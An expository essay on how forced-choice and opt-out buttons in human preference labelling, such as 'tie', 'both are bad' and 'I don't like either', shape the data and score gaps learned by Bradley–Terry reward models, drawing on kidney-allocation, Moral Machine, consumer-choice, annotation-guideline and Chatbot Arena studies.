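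The average hides large differences between questions. On question 10, 35 of the 62 people chose the coin, more than on any other question, while 22 chose the majority patient and 5 the minority patient. Random picking would have given the minority patient 36% of the forced vote. In fact the forced group split 54 to 6, or 10%. On question 1, random picking would have predicted 29% and the forced group gave 37%, which is within the range of chance for 60 people. (The paper's table lists 2 coin votes for question 1, but it takes 26 to make up the group and the reported total.)

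In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote of 54 to 6 corresponds to a score gap of ln 9, or 2.20. Splitting the coin votes on the same question equally between the two patients would give a gap of 0.56. A reward model trained on the forced votes would therefore score one patient well above the other on the question that left most people undecided.

In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. One drink a week apparently seemed too small a difference to decide who lives, but participants used it to break the tie when they had to choose. The Bradley–Terry model infers a large gap from near-unanimous votes, so it cannot distinguish a weak preference that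 nearly everyone shares from a strong one.

The same could happen with two correct answers to a question about wine stains, one of which has slightly neater formatting. If most raters use the formatting to break the tie, the reward model will learn to give formatting a lot of weight.

Forcing a choice did not change which patient came out ahead on any of the 15 questions. Somebody who only needed to know which patient was more popular could have left out the coin option without changing the result. But reward models also learn the margin, which differed between the two groups.

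### Three reasons for having no preference

People can be undecided because the options are too similar, because of how good the options are in themselves, or because each option has merits that the other lacks. McElfresh and colleagues turned these reasons, drawn from psychology, philosophy and economics, into formulas. In each formula, a person gives a score to choosing A, choosing B and flipping a coin. Each formula then converts the scores into probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula does, with a third term in the denominator for the coin.

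Let u(A) and u(B) be the values a person places on options A and B, and let λ be a threshold that varies from person to person.

| Reason for flipping the coin | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The options are too similar | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| The options are too different | u(A) − u(B) | Twice the size of the difference, minus λ |
| Neither is good enough | u(A) | λ |
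| Both are good enough | u(A) | Twice the lower of u(A) and u(B), minus λ |
| Their merits conflict | A's lead on the quality where it compares worst with B | λ |

The score for choosing B is the same with A and B swapped. The researchers admit that "too different" is a strange reason to be undecided and included it for completeness. For "neither is good enough", λ is an acceptance threshold, the minimum quality the rater will accept in an answer.

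Two raters who value the answers identically can respond very differently if they flip a coin for different reasons. Suppose both think the wine-stain answers are poor, with A at −1 and B at −3. The first flips a coin only when answers are similar, with λ = 1. The scores for A, B and the coin are 2, −2 and 1, so this rater chooses A 72% of the time and the coin 27%. The second flips a coin when neither answer reaches an acceptance threshold of 0. The scores are −1, −3 and 0, so this rater chooses A only 26% of the time and the coin 71%.

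Without the coin, the second rater must choose A or B. McElfresh and colleagues assume that people who would have flipped it either think again until they settle on an option or pick one at random. If the rater always thinks again, A wins 88% of the time and the best-fitting score gap is 2, which is the true difference. If the rater always picks at random, A wins 61% of the time and the best-fitting gap is 0.46. The developer sees only clicks on A and B, so can't tell which kind of rater produced them.

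The second study tested the formulas on 264 people, half of whom could flip a coin. Each person judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. The researchers fitted every formula to half of a person's answers and checked its predictions on the other half. They left out 26 people in the coin group who never used the coin.

| Best-fitting model | People with the coin (106) | People without it (132) |
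|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 | 26 |
| Too different | 11 | 31 |
| Neither good enough | 8 | 1 |
| Both good enough | 22 | 1 |
| Merits conflict | 0 | 2 |
| Standard choice formula | 5 | 4 |
| Random choice | 1 | 6 |
| Small neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single reason accounted for everyone. When people had the coin, "too similar" did best of the reasons, followed by "both good enough". The neural network did best for more people than any formula did, but when the coin was available, its typical predictions were slightly worse than random choice, probably because 20 answers are far too few to train it.

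The reason "both good enough" was almost absent in the group without the coin. People who cannot decline may judge the patients differently, or the researchers' assumptions about forced choices may be wrong. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data. Either way, forced answers alone would have given little sign of this reason.

"Merits conflict" may have failed because of its formula rather than because of how people decide. The formula counts only the quality on which a patient compares worst, so a patient who is 30 years younger but has one more drink gets no credit for being younger. Findings about who should get a kidney also have limited relevance to chatbots. Some people flip a coin between patients because it seems fair, or because they don't want to be responsible for a death, and neither motive is likely to influence someone comparing two sets of laundry tips.

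### When one rater's priorities conflict

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe conflict less rigidly. They assume that a person has several priorities of different importance, and they add up the support for each option separately. The person is indifferent if neither option has much support, and conflicted if both have plenty and the totals are close. For example, a person would be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but conflicted about whether it should hit their mother or 1,000 strangers.

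In the example below, a rater is indifferent if the total support is below 0.25, and conflicted if the total is higher but the difference in support between the two answers is less than a quarter of the total.

| Pair of answers | Support for A | Support for B | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Indifferent |
| A is accurate but cold, B is warm but vague | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.04 | Conflicted |

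The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. With the noise level that Flanigan and Si chose for their simulations, the probability of choosing A is 0.60 in both rows. A developer who forces a choice cannot tell a rater who doesn't care from one who cares a lot about both sides.

Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in 20 existing interviews, in which people each talked through three kidney decisions. Eighteen of the 20 hedged, went back and forth or showed some other sign of difficulty at least once. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Thinking aloud to an interviewer probably brings out more doubt than clicking through a screen, but the interviews at least show that the doubt exists.

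They used computer simulations to measure the drawbacks of forced choices, so the figures that follow involve no human raters. The task was to choose which of five candidates should receive a benefit. Each simulated person had five priorities, one for each feature of a candidate. A program tried to learn how much each priority mattered by presenting two candidates at a time and requiring a choice. The program assumed the Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people were indifferent or conflicted, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority that favoured one candidate clearly enough, or chose the candidate most like themselves.

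Flanigan and Si then let the program choose among new candidates. They measured how much worse its choices were than the best candidates, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst.

| How people settled indecision | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, the program chose well, but its estimates of how much each priority mattered to people were quite inaccurate, off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people defaulted to their most important priority, the program overestimated that priority's importance in 38 of 40 runs. Random choices also caused errors, but these did not consistently favor any one priority.

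The small average losses may understate the risk in RLHF, because fine-tuning can steer the language model towards the cases where the reward model is most wrong. Flanigan and Si did not simulate fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the average or the worst-case loss is the better guide.

In a simulation, people could report that they were undecided. With thresholds of 0.4 for both indifference and conflict, a program that used these reports had a total error of 0.014 in its estimates after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. When the undecided answers were thrown away, the error was 0.34. Even when people were forced to choose and their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, it was 0.16. The program that used the reports needed about 25 questions to get below 0.05, and separate buttons for indifference and conflict were hardly better than a single "undecided"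 button.

People can teach a program more by declining to choose between two options than by picking one. A click on A shows only that A is probably better, by a little or a lot. An answer of "undecided" shows that the two options are about equally good, or that little separates them on anything the person values, which can rule out many more possible sets of priorities. This advantage disappeared when the thresholds for choosing were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

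Real raters would probably do less well than the simulated people, who reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might overuse the indecision option because it saves effort. The program also picked the most informative questions, which may have made the reports of indecision more useful than they would be with random pairs. It also started with a list of the five features that mattered. Chatbot developers have no such list, and they would need a statistical model that can learn from ties.

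### An option to treat everyone equally

The best-known dispute about forced choice concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a car should save when it cannot save everyone. Users had to choose between two groups. The results suggested, among other things, that people want cars to favour women over men and the rich over the poor.

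Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey. One version made people choose which group the car should save and which it should kill. The other also let them choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. With only two options, 87.7% of people saved the women rather than the men. When equal treatment was also on offer, 97.9% picked it.

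A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a score gap of ln(87.7/12.3), or 1.96, in favour of saving women. In the group that was not forced to choose, at most 2.1% of people wanted the car to favour women.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. They pointed to a second study in which Bigman and Gray had reworded the third option so that the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Some of that drop could be due to the different sample, as the second study recruited only Americans and did not try to represent the population. Even with the harsher wording, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The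 exception was lawfulness, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the middle meaning that it should make no difference. Most of the strong preferences from their earlier choices remained: users still wanted to save more lives, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally. For gender and fitness, where the earlier choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common slider position was the middle. The only clear contradiction was on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in their choices but asked for equal treatment on the slider. The sliders started at an estimate based on each user's choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

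Gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine but produced an 87.7% majority in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice survey. Much of this gap probably arose because Moral Machine users compared groups that differed in several ways at once and could usually choose based on something more important than gender, while Bigman and Gray's participants had only gender to go on. The same reasoning suggests that raters are most likely to rely on tie-breakers when two chatbot answers are almost the same, as they were on the ChatGPT screen that Lambert reproduces.

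People may want a car to ignore gender but still lean towards saving women if they must choose, so choosing women in one format and equal treatment in the other is not necessarily a contradiction. Bigman and Paulo later argued that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and proposed asking about impartiality instead.

Two options can also be enough if one of them is what people want. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 people had to choose between a car that considered personal features such as age and gender and one that considered only matters such as the number of lives at stake. Of these people, 89.9% picked the car that ignored personal features.

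### Shoppers who may walk away

Consumer researchers have studied indecision for longer, because shoppers can usually leave without buying anything. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked students to imagine buying products such as an answering machine. They could choose a product, or put off the decision while they gathered information or looked for something else. When Dhar added a second product about as attractive as the first, the share of students who put off the decision rose by 12%. The number of features on which the products differed, two or four, made no significant difference. The students seem to have hesitated because the products were close in overall appeal, which resembles the "too similar" reason in the kidney study.

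Dhar separates indifference, where people don't mind which product they get, from indecision, where they aren't ready to commit. A single no-choice button records both the same way. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate them with an experiment that let people select several items at once, in both forced and free choices.

Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported in 2003 that a no-choice option took more customers from products that were average in every respect, and from compromises between two extremes, than from their rivals. They attributed this to uncertain shoppers picking the safe product when they have to buy something. In *Coping with Ambivalence*, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) found over six studies that removing a neutral option changed how people judged options with strong good and bad features.

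If raters behave like these shoppers, forced choice would favour bland answers. A rater torn between the merits and faults of a bold answer might choose a bland one with no obvious faults, and a model trained on such choices would learn to give bland answers. This would be worth testing, since raters, unlike shoppers, don't have to live with what they choose.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether forcing people to choose makes them contradict themselves. Participants saw 26 different sets drawn from the same five headsets, and some won the headset they chose. One group had to choose every time. The other could select "I'm not choosing now", at a cost of £1 or less if that set later counted. According to a 2014 working paper of the same title, which the researchers later revised, the second group used this option for about one set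 in six. The share of people who contradicted themselves was 14 percentage points higher in the forced group, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined their two experiments. People who defer also make fewer choices that could contradict each other, which may explain part of the difference.

### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choice produces more usable labels for the same money, because developers who discard undecided answers still pay for them. In the first kidney study, each person in the forced group gave 15 usable verdicts, while each person with the coin gave an average of 10.6. Collecting 900 verdicts took 60 people without the coin and would have taken about 85 with it.

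Forcing a choice also means that a tired rater can't press "undecided" to avoid reading two long answers. Some raters will then make the effort and discover that they do have a preference. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some support for this. The gap in consistency between their two groups narrowed during the experiment, and they suggest that people who had to choose gradually worked out what they liked. But a rater determined to avoid effort can still click A every time. Those clicks look like real preferences, which is worse for the data than recording "undecided".

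Raters may also know more than they think they do. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had to say which of two almost equal pressures on a finger was greater, even when they felt no difference. Their guesses were right more often than chance. A rater who is unsure which answer is more accurate may also have a hunch worth recording, which would be lost if they clicked "undecided".

That argument works best when one answer is right. If both answers are accurate and the rater slightly prefers the formatting of one, a forced choice accurately records that preference but gives it far too much weight. Developers can avoid this by borrowing a method from election polls, which often ask undecided voters which way they lean. They could first ask raters whether they have a preference, then ask those who don't which answer they would pick if they had to. On question 10 of the kidney study,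 this would have recorded both that 35 people wanted to flip a coin and which patient each would have chosen without one. The method adds a click for every undecided rater, and some raters may claim a preference to avoid it.

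## What raters mean by "tie", "both are bad" and "I don't like either"

Developers who let raters pick neither answer have to decide what to write on the extra button. If it reads "tie", raters may click it for different reasons, but the developer receives the same label each time. Suppose five raters click "tie" after comparing two answers about the wine-stained jumper. One found both answers excellent, and another thought both would ruin the jumper. A third suspected that one was slightly better but couldn't tell which. A fourth knew nothing about wool, and the fifth avoids alcohol for religious reasons and didn't want to judge questions about wine.

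### Five reasons for picking neither answer

Some of the five raters could have told the developer how the two answers compare (a relative verdict), and some could have said whether an answer is good enough (an absolute verdict).

| State | Which answer is better? | Are they good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Neither | Yes |
| Equally bad | Neither | No |
| Too close to call | Perhaps one of them, but the rater can't tell which | The rater may well know |
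| Unable to judge | The rater doesn't know | The rater doesn't know |
| Unwilling to judge | The rater may know but won't say | The rater may know but won't say |

"Equally good" and "too close to call" are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses from the developer. A rater who has checked both answers and found them equally good has reached a judgment. A rater who finds the pair too close to call might change their mind after another look, and an expert might see the difference at once. It makes sense to send pairs that are too close to call to somebody else, but probably not pairs judged equally good.

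Two answers can both be unacceptable without being "equally bad". Suppose one answer about the jumper recommends hot water and the other recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool. A rater may reject both and still be sure that bleach is worse, but a single click can record only one of those judgements. *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on evaluating AI agents, has raters judge each pair of conversations on one named criterion. Its instructions remind them that a conversation can fail its task and still be the better one on that criterion.

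### How real projects label these states

Published projects distinguish between "tie", "both are bad" and "I don't like either" in very different ways. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that follows instructions in 101 languages. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) had workers in India use their phones to compare answers in ten Indian languages. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) used human verdicts to check an automatic scoring method. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), three senior scholars compared answers against a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset by Wang and colleagues has unusually detailed rules for undecided raters.

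The table shows which button a rater in each state would probably end up clicking.

| Project | Equally good | Equally bad | Too close to call | Unable to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Üstün and colleagues | "Both good" | "Both bad" | No button of its own | "Incomprehensible prompt", if the prompt is the problem |
| Wang and colleagues | "Slightly better" for the shorter answer | "Neither response is valid", if both are very bad | "Slightly better" for the shorter answer | A flag, for certain kinds of task |
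| Watts and colleagues | The better of the two, if at all possible | "Both are equal" | "Both are equal" | "Both are equal" |
| Sun and colleagues | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" |
| Sencar and colleagues | "Tie" | "Both Fail" | "Tie", if both are good | No button |

None of these projects had a button for raters who were simply unwilling to judge. The closest thing is a set of flags in HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters had to flag certain requests and leave them unrated, such as those for unsafe content or for medical or financial advice. Every rater had to follow this rule, so you can't tell from a flag whether the rater minded the task.

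### When "equal" doesn't mean equal

The button in PARIKSHA is labelled "Both are equal", and the paper's main text describes it as a tie between answers that are equally good or equally bad. But the instructions allowed raters to use it only if necessary, when they were "not able to analyse" the answers or when both were "blunders or garbage". If both answers were good, raters had to pick the very good one. A rater who followed these instructions would hardly ever click "Both are equal" for two equally good answers.

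The raters also recorded a spoken explanation of 20 to 35 seconds for each verdict, so someone could in principle find out what each click meant, which the vote alone doesn't show.

Some ties in the same data come from disagreement between raters. Three people judged each pair, and Watts and colleagues recorded the majority verdict. If one person chose the first answer, another chose the second and the third clicked "Both are equal", the researchers counted the pair as a tie, although two of the three had a preference.

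Suppose, for example, that two models are evenly matched, and three raters independently have a 40% chance of choosing each answer and a 20% chance of clicking "Both are equal". At least two raters will choose "Both are equal" for 10.4% of pairs, and all three will choose different options for another 19.2%. About two-thirds of the recorded ties would then come from disagreement. Real raters tend to agree more than this because they judge the same texts, and that would lower the share.

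Sun and colleagues used one label, "Both bad / cannot judge", both for pairs where both answers were wrong or malformed and for pairs that raters could not judge reliably. Raters chose it for 124 of 1,500 pairs (8.3%) and chose "Tie" for 36.5%. The labels don't show in how many of the 124 pairs raters thought both answers were bad and in how many they could not judge. The raters could see the correct answer, so they probably rarely lacked the knowledge to judge. A combined button would be much harder to interpret on a task without an answer key.

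Combining the two kinds of undecided verdict in one button did the researchers little harm. They wanted to know whether people ranked the models in the same order as the automatic scores did, and they counted either kind as half a win for each model. A developer who wanted to know how often the models failed would need two separate buttons.

Even separate buttons don't help if the developer merges the results. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) told raters to "feel free" to choose "Both good" or "Both bad", then counted both as ties. They were looking for prompts that would separate two models with as few human judgments as possible. One of their examples asks for a sentence containing "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One model wrote about a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and the other warned against jumping in without a swimsuit. Both sentences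 are fine, so the pair reveals little about which model is better. Two nonsense sentences would reveal just as little, but a developer trying to improve the models would want to know whether both answers were good or both were bad.

Üstün and colleagues based their rules for raters on those of Boubdir and colleagues, but said that raters should use ties sparingly. Even so, ties were common when raters compared the Aya model with a version that had extra safety training. On 200 ordinary prompts, raters on average preferred the original model in 36% of cases and the safer version in 28%, and called 36% ties. In Hindi, 59% were ties. Üstün and colleagues took the ties as a sign that people found the two versions about equally helpful, which is sensible because raters were only comparing one version with the other. But ties include pairs that were equally bad as well as pairs that were equally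 good, so we can't tell from the Hindi result whether the two versions wrote Hindi well.

Their label "Incomprehensible prompt" covers only one way of being unable to judge. It fits a rater who faces a badly translated question, but not one who understands a question about tax law and doesn't know which answer is correct. In a separate safety test, raters could also flag incomprehensible prompts, but none did.

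### How bad is "bad"?

Whether a rater chooses "both bad" depends on their threshold for an acceptable answer. Wang and colleagues set this threshold very low. Raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and could choose "Neither response is valid" only if both scored 1 or 2. The guidelines reserved this option for "egregious issues". If both answers had faults but broadly did what the user had asked, raters had to pick one.

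The guidelines also blurred the distinction between "unacceptable" and "equal". Raters who chose "Neither response is valid" had to begin their written explanation with "@Response 1 is as unhelpful as @Response 2". A rater who chose this option after scoring one answer 1 and the other 2, both very bad by these rules, had to write that they were equally unhelpful.

A single click on this button removed the whole comparison from the dataset, even if the other raters had chosen a winner. Suppose each rater independently has a 10% chance of clicking it. With three raters, the developer would lose 27% of comparisons, and with five raters 41%. The real losses should be smaller, since raters will mostly object to the same pairs. Still, adding raters makes it more likely that one of them will be strict enough to remove a pair.

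Sencar and colleagues came closest to clearly separating pairs of equally good answers from pairs of bad ones. Their three scholars were to choose "Tie" only when both answers were of comparably high quality, and "Both Fail" when neither was adequate or both contained critical errors, such as invented quotations. The scholars had helped develop the framework they were applying, and they judged the same 150 pairs of answers from a baseline model and a newly trained one. Yet one chose "Both Fail" for 32.0% of the pairs, and the other two for 6.0% and 5.3%. All three still preferred the new model overall.

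The same scholar can also apply different thresholds to the same answer. One of the more lenient scholars marked 21 pairs as "Both Fail" when comparing the baseline model with a second new model. On the same 21 questions, when comparing the baseline with the first new model, the scholar chose "Both Fail" once, preferred the new model six times, and chose a tie or the baseline 14 times. If the baseline's answers were the same in both comparisons, as they appear to have been, the scholar rejected 14 answers in one comparison that they accepted in the other.

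Sencar and colleagues suggest that further training had made some of the second model's answers worse, which could explain the six pairs in which the first new model won. It can't explain the other 14, because a tie was supposed to mean that both answers were good. "Both Fail" was therefore not a fixed property of the answers. The scholar may have changed their mind, or an answer may look more acceptable next to some answers than next to others.

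### What happens to close calls

HelpSteer3-Preference has no "tie" button. Raters who considered two answers tied had to mark the shorter one as slightly better, and to use their own judgment only if the lengths were the same. People forced to choose in the kidney study found their own tie-breaker, whereas here the developer picked it. Every tie a rater resolves by this rule therefore trains the reward model to favour shorter answers.

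This rule also makes ties harder to find afterwards. Wang and colleagues averaged the raters' verdicts and left a comparison out of training if the average rounded to zero. Verdicts will often cancel out when raters break ties at random, but if the raters all favour the shorter answer, their verdicts will agree and the tie will enter the training data as a preference.

Another project, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), included pairs that differed only in punctuation or a few characters. It instructed raters to mark one answer as slightly better if the difference was marginal, and about 18% of the labels were in the "slightly better" categories. The researchers trained on these labels exactly as they did on the others, as Anthropic's developers had done with slight preferences on their eight-point scale.

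PADMÉ's raters must also pick a side, but they rate their confidence as 0 for "a guess", 50 for leaning one way or 100 for certain. This records close calls without a third option, and the developer can give guesses less weight or leave them out. However, a rater might guess because the conversations are equally good, equally bad or on too difficult a subject, and the confidence score does not separate these reasons.

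### "I don't like either", word by word

A consumer app might offer "I don't like either" as its third option, which is friendlier than "tie" or "both bad". People understand it immediately, but it's less clear what a developer can conclude when someone clicks it.

The "I" in "I don't like either" prompts raters to give a personal reaction. That suits a developer who wants to know what people enjoy, but it conflicts with instructions to apply a written standard. A rater who hates bullet points could truthfully click the button for two bulleted answers that would score highly under the company's guidelines.

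Raters who choose "I don't like either" are expressing a taste rather than identifying a fault. Suppose someone asks how to get a wool jumper back to its old size after a boil wash, and both answers correctly explain that badly felted wool won't recover. The owner could dislike both answers without finding anything wrong with either. If the developer takes the click to mean that both answers were bad, it may train the model to offer false hope.

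"I don't like either" is also vague about strength. Literally, it applies to any rater who likes neither answer, including one who finds both acceptable but dull. But in everyday English, "I don't like it" usually means "I dislike it", so a rater with two dull answers has to guess which meaning the developer intended.

Clicking "I don't like either" rejects both answers. A rater who likes both equally has no button for that and must choose A or B, which records a preference they don't have. A rater who dislikes both can click "I don't like either" without saying which is less bad, even if they know. The developer then doesn't learn which answer was better on the prompts where the model does worst, which are probably the ones where it most needs guidance.

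People may also read "I don't like either" as a request for other answers, if the app responds to the click by producing two new ones. Someone looking for a name for a cat might reject ten good pairs of suggestions just to see what comes next. Those clicks aren't evidence that the names were bad, because the person only wanted more choice.

"Both are bad" avoids some of these problems because it points to a fault in the answers and sounds less like a request. "Neither is good enough to use" is more specific because it gives raters a threshold. But a rater who likes both answers can't use either label, and the labels don't record which answer is worse.

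### One hundred raters and five sets of buttons

In an invented example, 100 people compare the same two answers. Thirty prefer A, 10 prefer B, 25 find the answers equally good, 20 find both unacceptable and 15 can't judge.

What the developer records depends on what people do when no button fits, so the example needs some assumptions:

- Anyone who has a fitting button clicks it.
- If A and B are the only buttons, the 60 people without a preference split evenly between them.
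- If "Tie" is the only third option, all 60 click it to avoid choosing.
- If "I don't like either" is the only third option, the 15 who can't judge use it as a way out. The 25 who like both answers must choose, and split 13 to 12 in favour of A.

| Buttons besides A and B | A | B | Other clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | None |
| "Tie" | 30 | 10 | 60 "Tie" |
| "I don't like either" | 43 | 22 | 35 "I don't like either" |
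| "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" | 30 | 10 | 25 "Tie", 35 "Both bad / cannot judge" |
| "Both good", "Both bad" and "Can't tell" | 30 | 10 | 25 "Both good", 20 "Both bad", 15 "Can't tell" |

The people and the answers are the same in every row. But a developer who saw only the "Tie" screen might conclude that most people found the answers equally good, when only 25 did. Another who saw only the "I don't like either" screen might count 35 dissatisfied people, although only 20 found the answers unacceptable.

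The choice of buttons also changes the clicks on A and B. If the developer trains a reward model on these clicks alone, the best-fitting score gap in A's favour is ln(60/40), or 0.41, with two buttons. It is ln(43/22), or 0.67, with "I don't like either", and ln(30/10), or 1.10, with any of the other three sets of buttons. Adding "I don't like either" removes some of the random clicks, but people who like both answers still click A or B at random.

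The two-button result depends heavily on how the 20 people who find both answers unacceptable choose, and the example assumes that they split evenly. If they all thought B was less bad, A and B would get 50 clicks each and the gap would disappear. If they all thought A was less bad, A would lead by 70 to 30 and the gap would be 0.85. The five-button set describes the five groups most fully, but it would record the same numbers in all three cases. To learn which unacceptable answer is worse, the developer would have to ask a second question.

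### Experiments on opt-out wording

Comparing tie rates across real projects won't show how much the labels matter, because the models, prompts and raters differ as well. In *HREF* (2024), which tested how well language models follow instructions, raters could choose "tie" but did so in only 4.9% of their judgments, while raters in the study by Sun and colleagues did so for 36.5% of pairs. The wording may have contributed, but *HREF* also admitted only raters who had correctly judged at least nine out of ten easily distinguishable pairs, which may have taught them to expect a winner. Boubdir and colleagues found that ties were less common between models from different families than between two sizes of the same model.

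Testing the effect of a label would require an experiment that changes the label and keeps everything else the same. Each project in the earlier table gave its raters a single set of labels, so none of them tested this. Consumer choice researchers have run such experiments on the option to decline. In 2003, Andreas Kontoleon and Mitsuyasu Yabe compared two ways of opting out in a study of British shoppers' attitudes to genetically modified food. One version let people who didn't want the products on offer buy nothing, and the other let them stay with their usual brand. The opt-out offered affected the estimates of what shoppers valued.

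This makes sense because "nothing" and "my usual brand" give shoppers different things to compare a product with. Someone may prefer an unfamiliar box of eggs to no eggs, but not to the eggs they normally buy. Similarly, raters might compare the answers with a standard of quality when the button is labelled "Both are bad", but with whatever the model might write next when it is labelled "Show me two more". The analogy is imperfect because the shoppers' opt-outs differed in outcome as well as wording. It should work best in a chat app where clicking the button produces new answers, and less well for paid raters who get another task whatever they click.

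Offering several ways to decline can also help separate people's reasons, which a single "tie" button can't do. In an experiment published in 2009, Eli Fenichel and colleagues gave different groups different "no opinion" options in a survey about environmental choices. They used multiple "no opinion" responses to distinguish people who valued the alternatives equally from people who might just have been saving effort.

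### When the two products are identical

Food scientists have tested whether people decline to choose when both options are the same. In 2005, Kathryn Chapman and Harry Lawless reported tests in which people tasted identical dairy samples and could answer "no preference". Most still said they preferred one of the samples, and these preferences must have come from something other than a difference between the samples.

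Few people expect a researcher to hand them the same drink twice, so even careful tasters may have searched for a difference until they found one. The same drink can also taste different on the second sip. Whatever the reason, some people with no real preference don't press a "no preference" button.

Similar behaviour would change the results in the example with 100 raters, which assumed that all 60 people without a preference would click "Tie" when they could. Suppose only 20 of them do, and the other 40 split evenly between A and B. The developer then records 50 clicks for A, 30 for B and 20 ties. The score gap from the clicks on A and B falls from 1.10 to 0.51, close to the 0.41 that the developer would have got with no "Tie" button.

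To allow for this, food scientists Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony proposed in 2007 that each taster should judge an identical pair as well as the pair of interest. Researchers can then use how often these tasters claim a preference between identical samples as a baseline for the real comparison.

The method is harder to use with chatbot answers because raters can easily see that two texts are identical, whereas tasters can't see that two cups hold the same milk. Most raters would presumably click "tie" if they could. A fairer test would use answers that differ on the surface but not in quality, though somebody would first have to establish that they were equally good. The pairs in *AlpacaFarm* that differed only in punctuation came close, but its raters were instructed to call one answer slightly better.

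## How "tie" and "both are bad" votes behave on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the public ranking site, shows "Tie" and "Both are bad" buttons on the same screen. By August 2024, visitors had clicked each more than 300,000 times. No other public source has nearly as many of these votes collected with one set of buttons.

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and keeps anonymous until after the vote. A copy of the page's code from early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, has four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "Tie" and "Both are bad". The rules above the buttons included the instruction "vote for the better one!" and let visitors keep chatting "until you identify a winner". *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, describes the task in much the same way.

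Under these rules, voters compare the two answers with each other, but "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, and the rules don't define how bad an answer has to be. In a later post about the site, LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, told voters they might find that both responses "aren't up to your standards", which leaves each voter to decide what is acceptable.

### A model of the vote

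*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) proposes a simple rule for when a voter rejects both answers. Let q(A) and q(B) be the quality the voter sees in each answer, and let r be the voter's acceptance threshold.

- If the higher of q(A) and q(B) is below r, the voter clicks "Both are bad".
- Otherwise, the voter picks the better answer.

Suppose a voter clicks "Both are bad" when both responses fall below some threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. This rule doesn't cover ties. If the voter rates A at 6 out of 10 and B at 4, they click "A is better" with a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 7, the same voter clicks "Both are bad", even though they still rate A two points higher.

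The vote could also change while the threshold stays the same. If the voter reads more carefully and spots a mistake that lowers A to 4, both answers fall below 5. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either case, because you can't tell from a click whether someone raised their standards or noticed more faults.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues tested whether people judge the same AI model more harshly over time. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so the researchers kept only dated versions that vendors describe as fixed and models with published weights, which should have stayed the same. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers measured how votes on each pair changed, so the arrival of better models on the site could not produce a trend by itself.

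| Votes on the same pair of models | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| "Tie" | 19.0% | −0.09 points (not significant) | +0.05 points (not significant) |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points (not significant) | 0.00 points |

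A decisive vote is one that picks a winner. The last row covers only pairs with a clear difference in rating.

The rise is also visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Models on the site got much better between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "Both are bad" went from 19.4% to 20.6% of votes across all battles, including those with new models, so its share of votes did not reflect the improvement.

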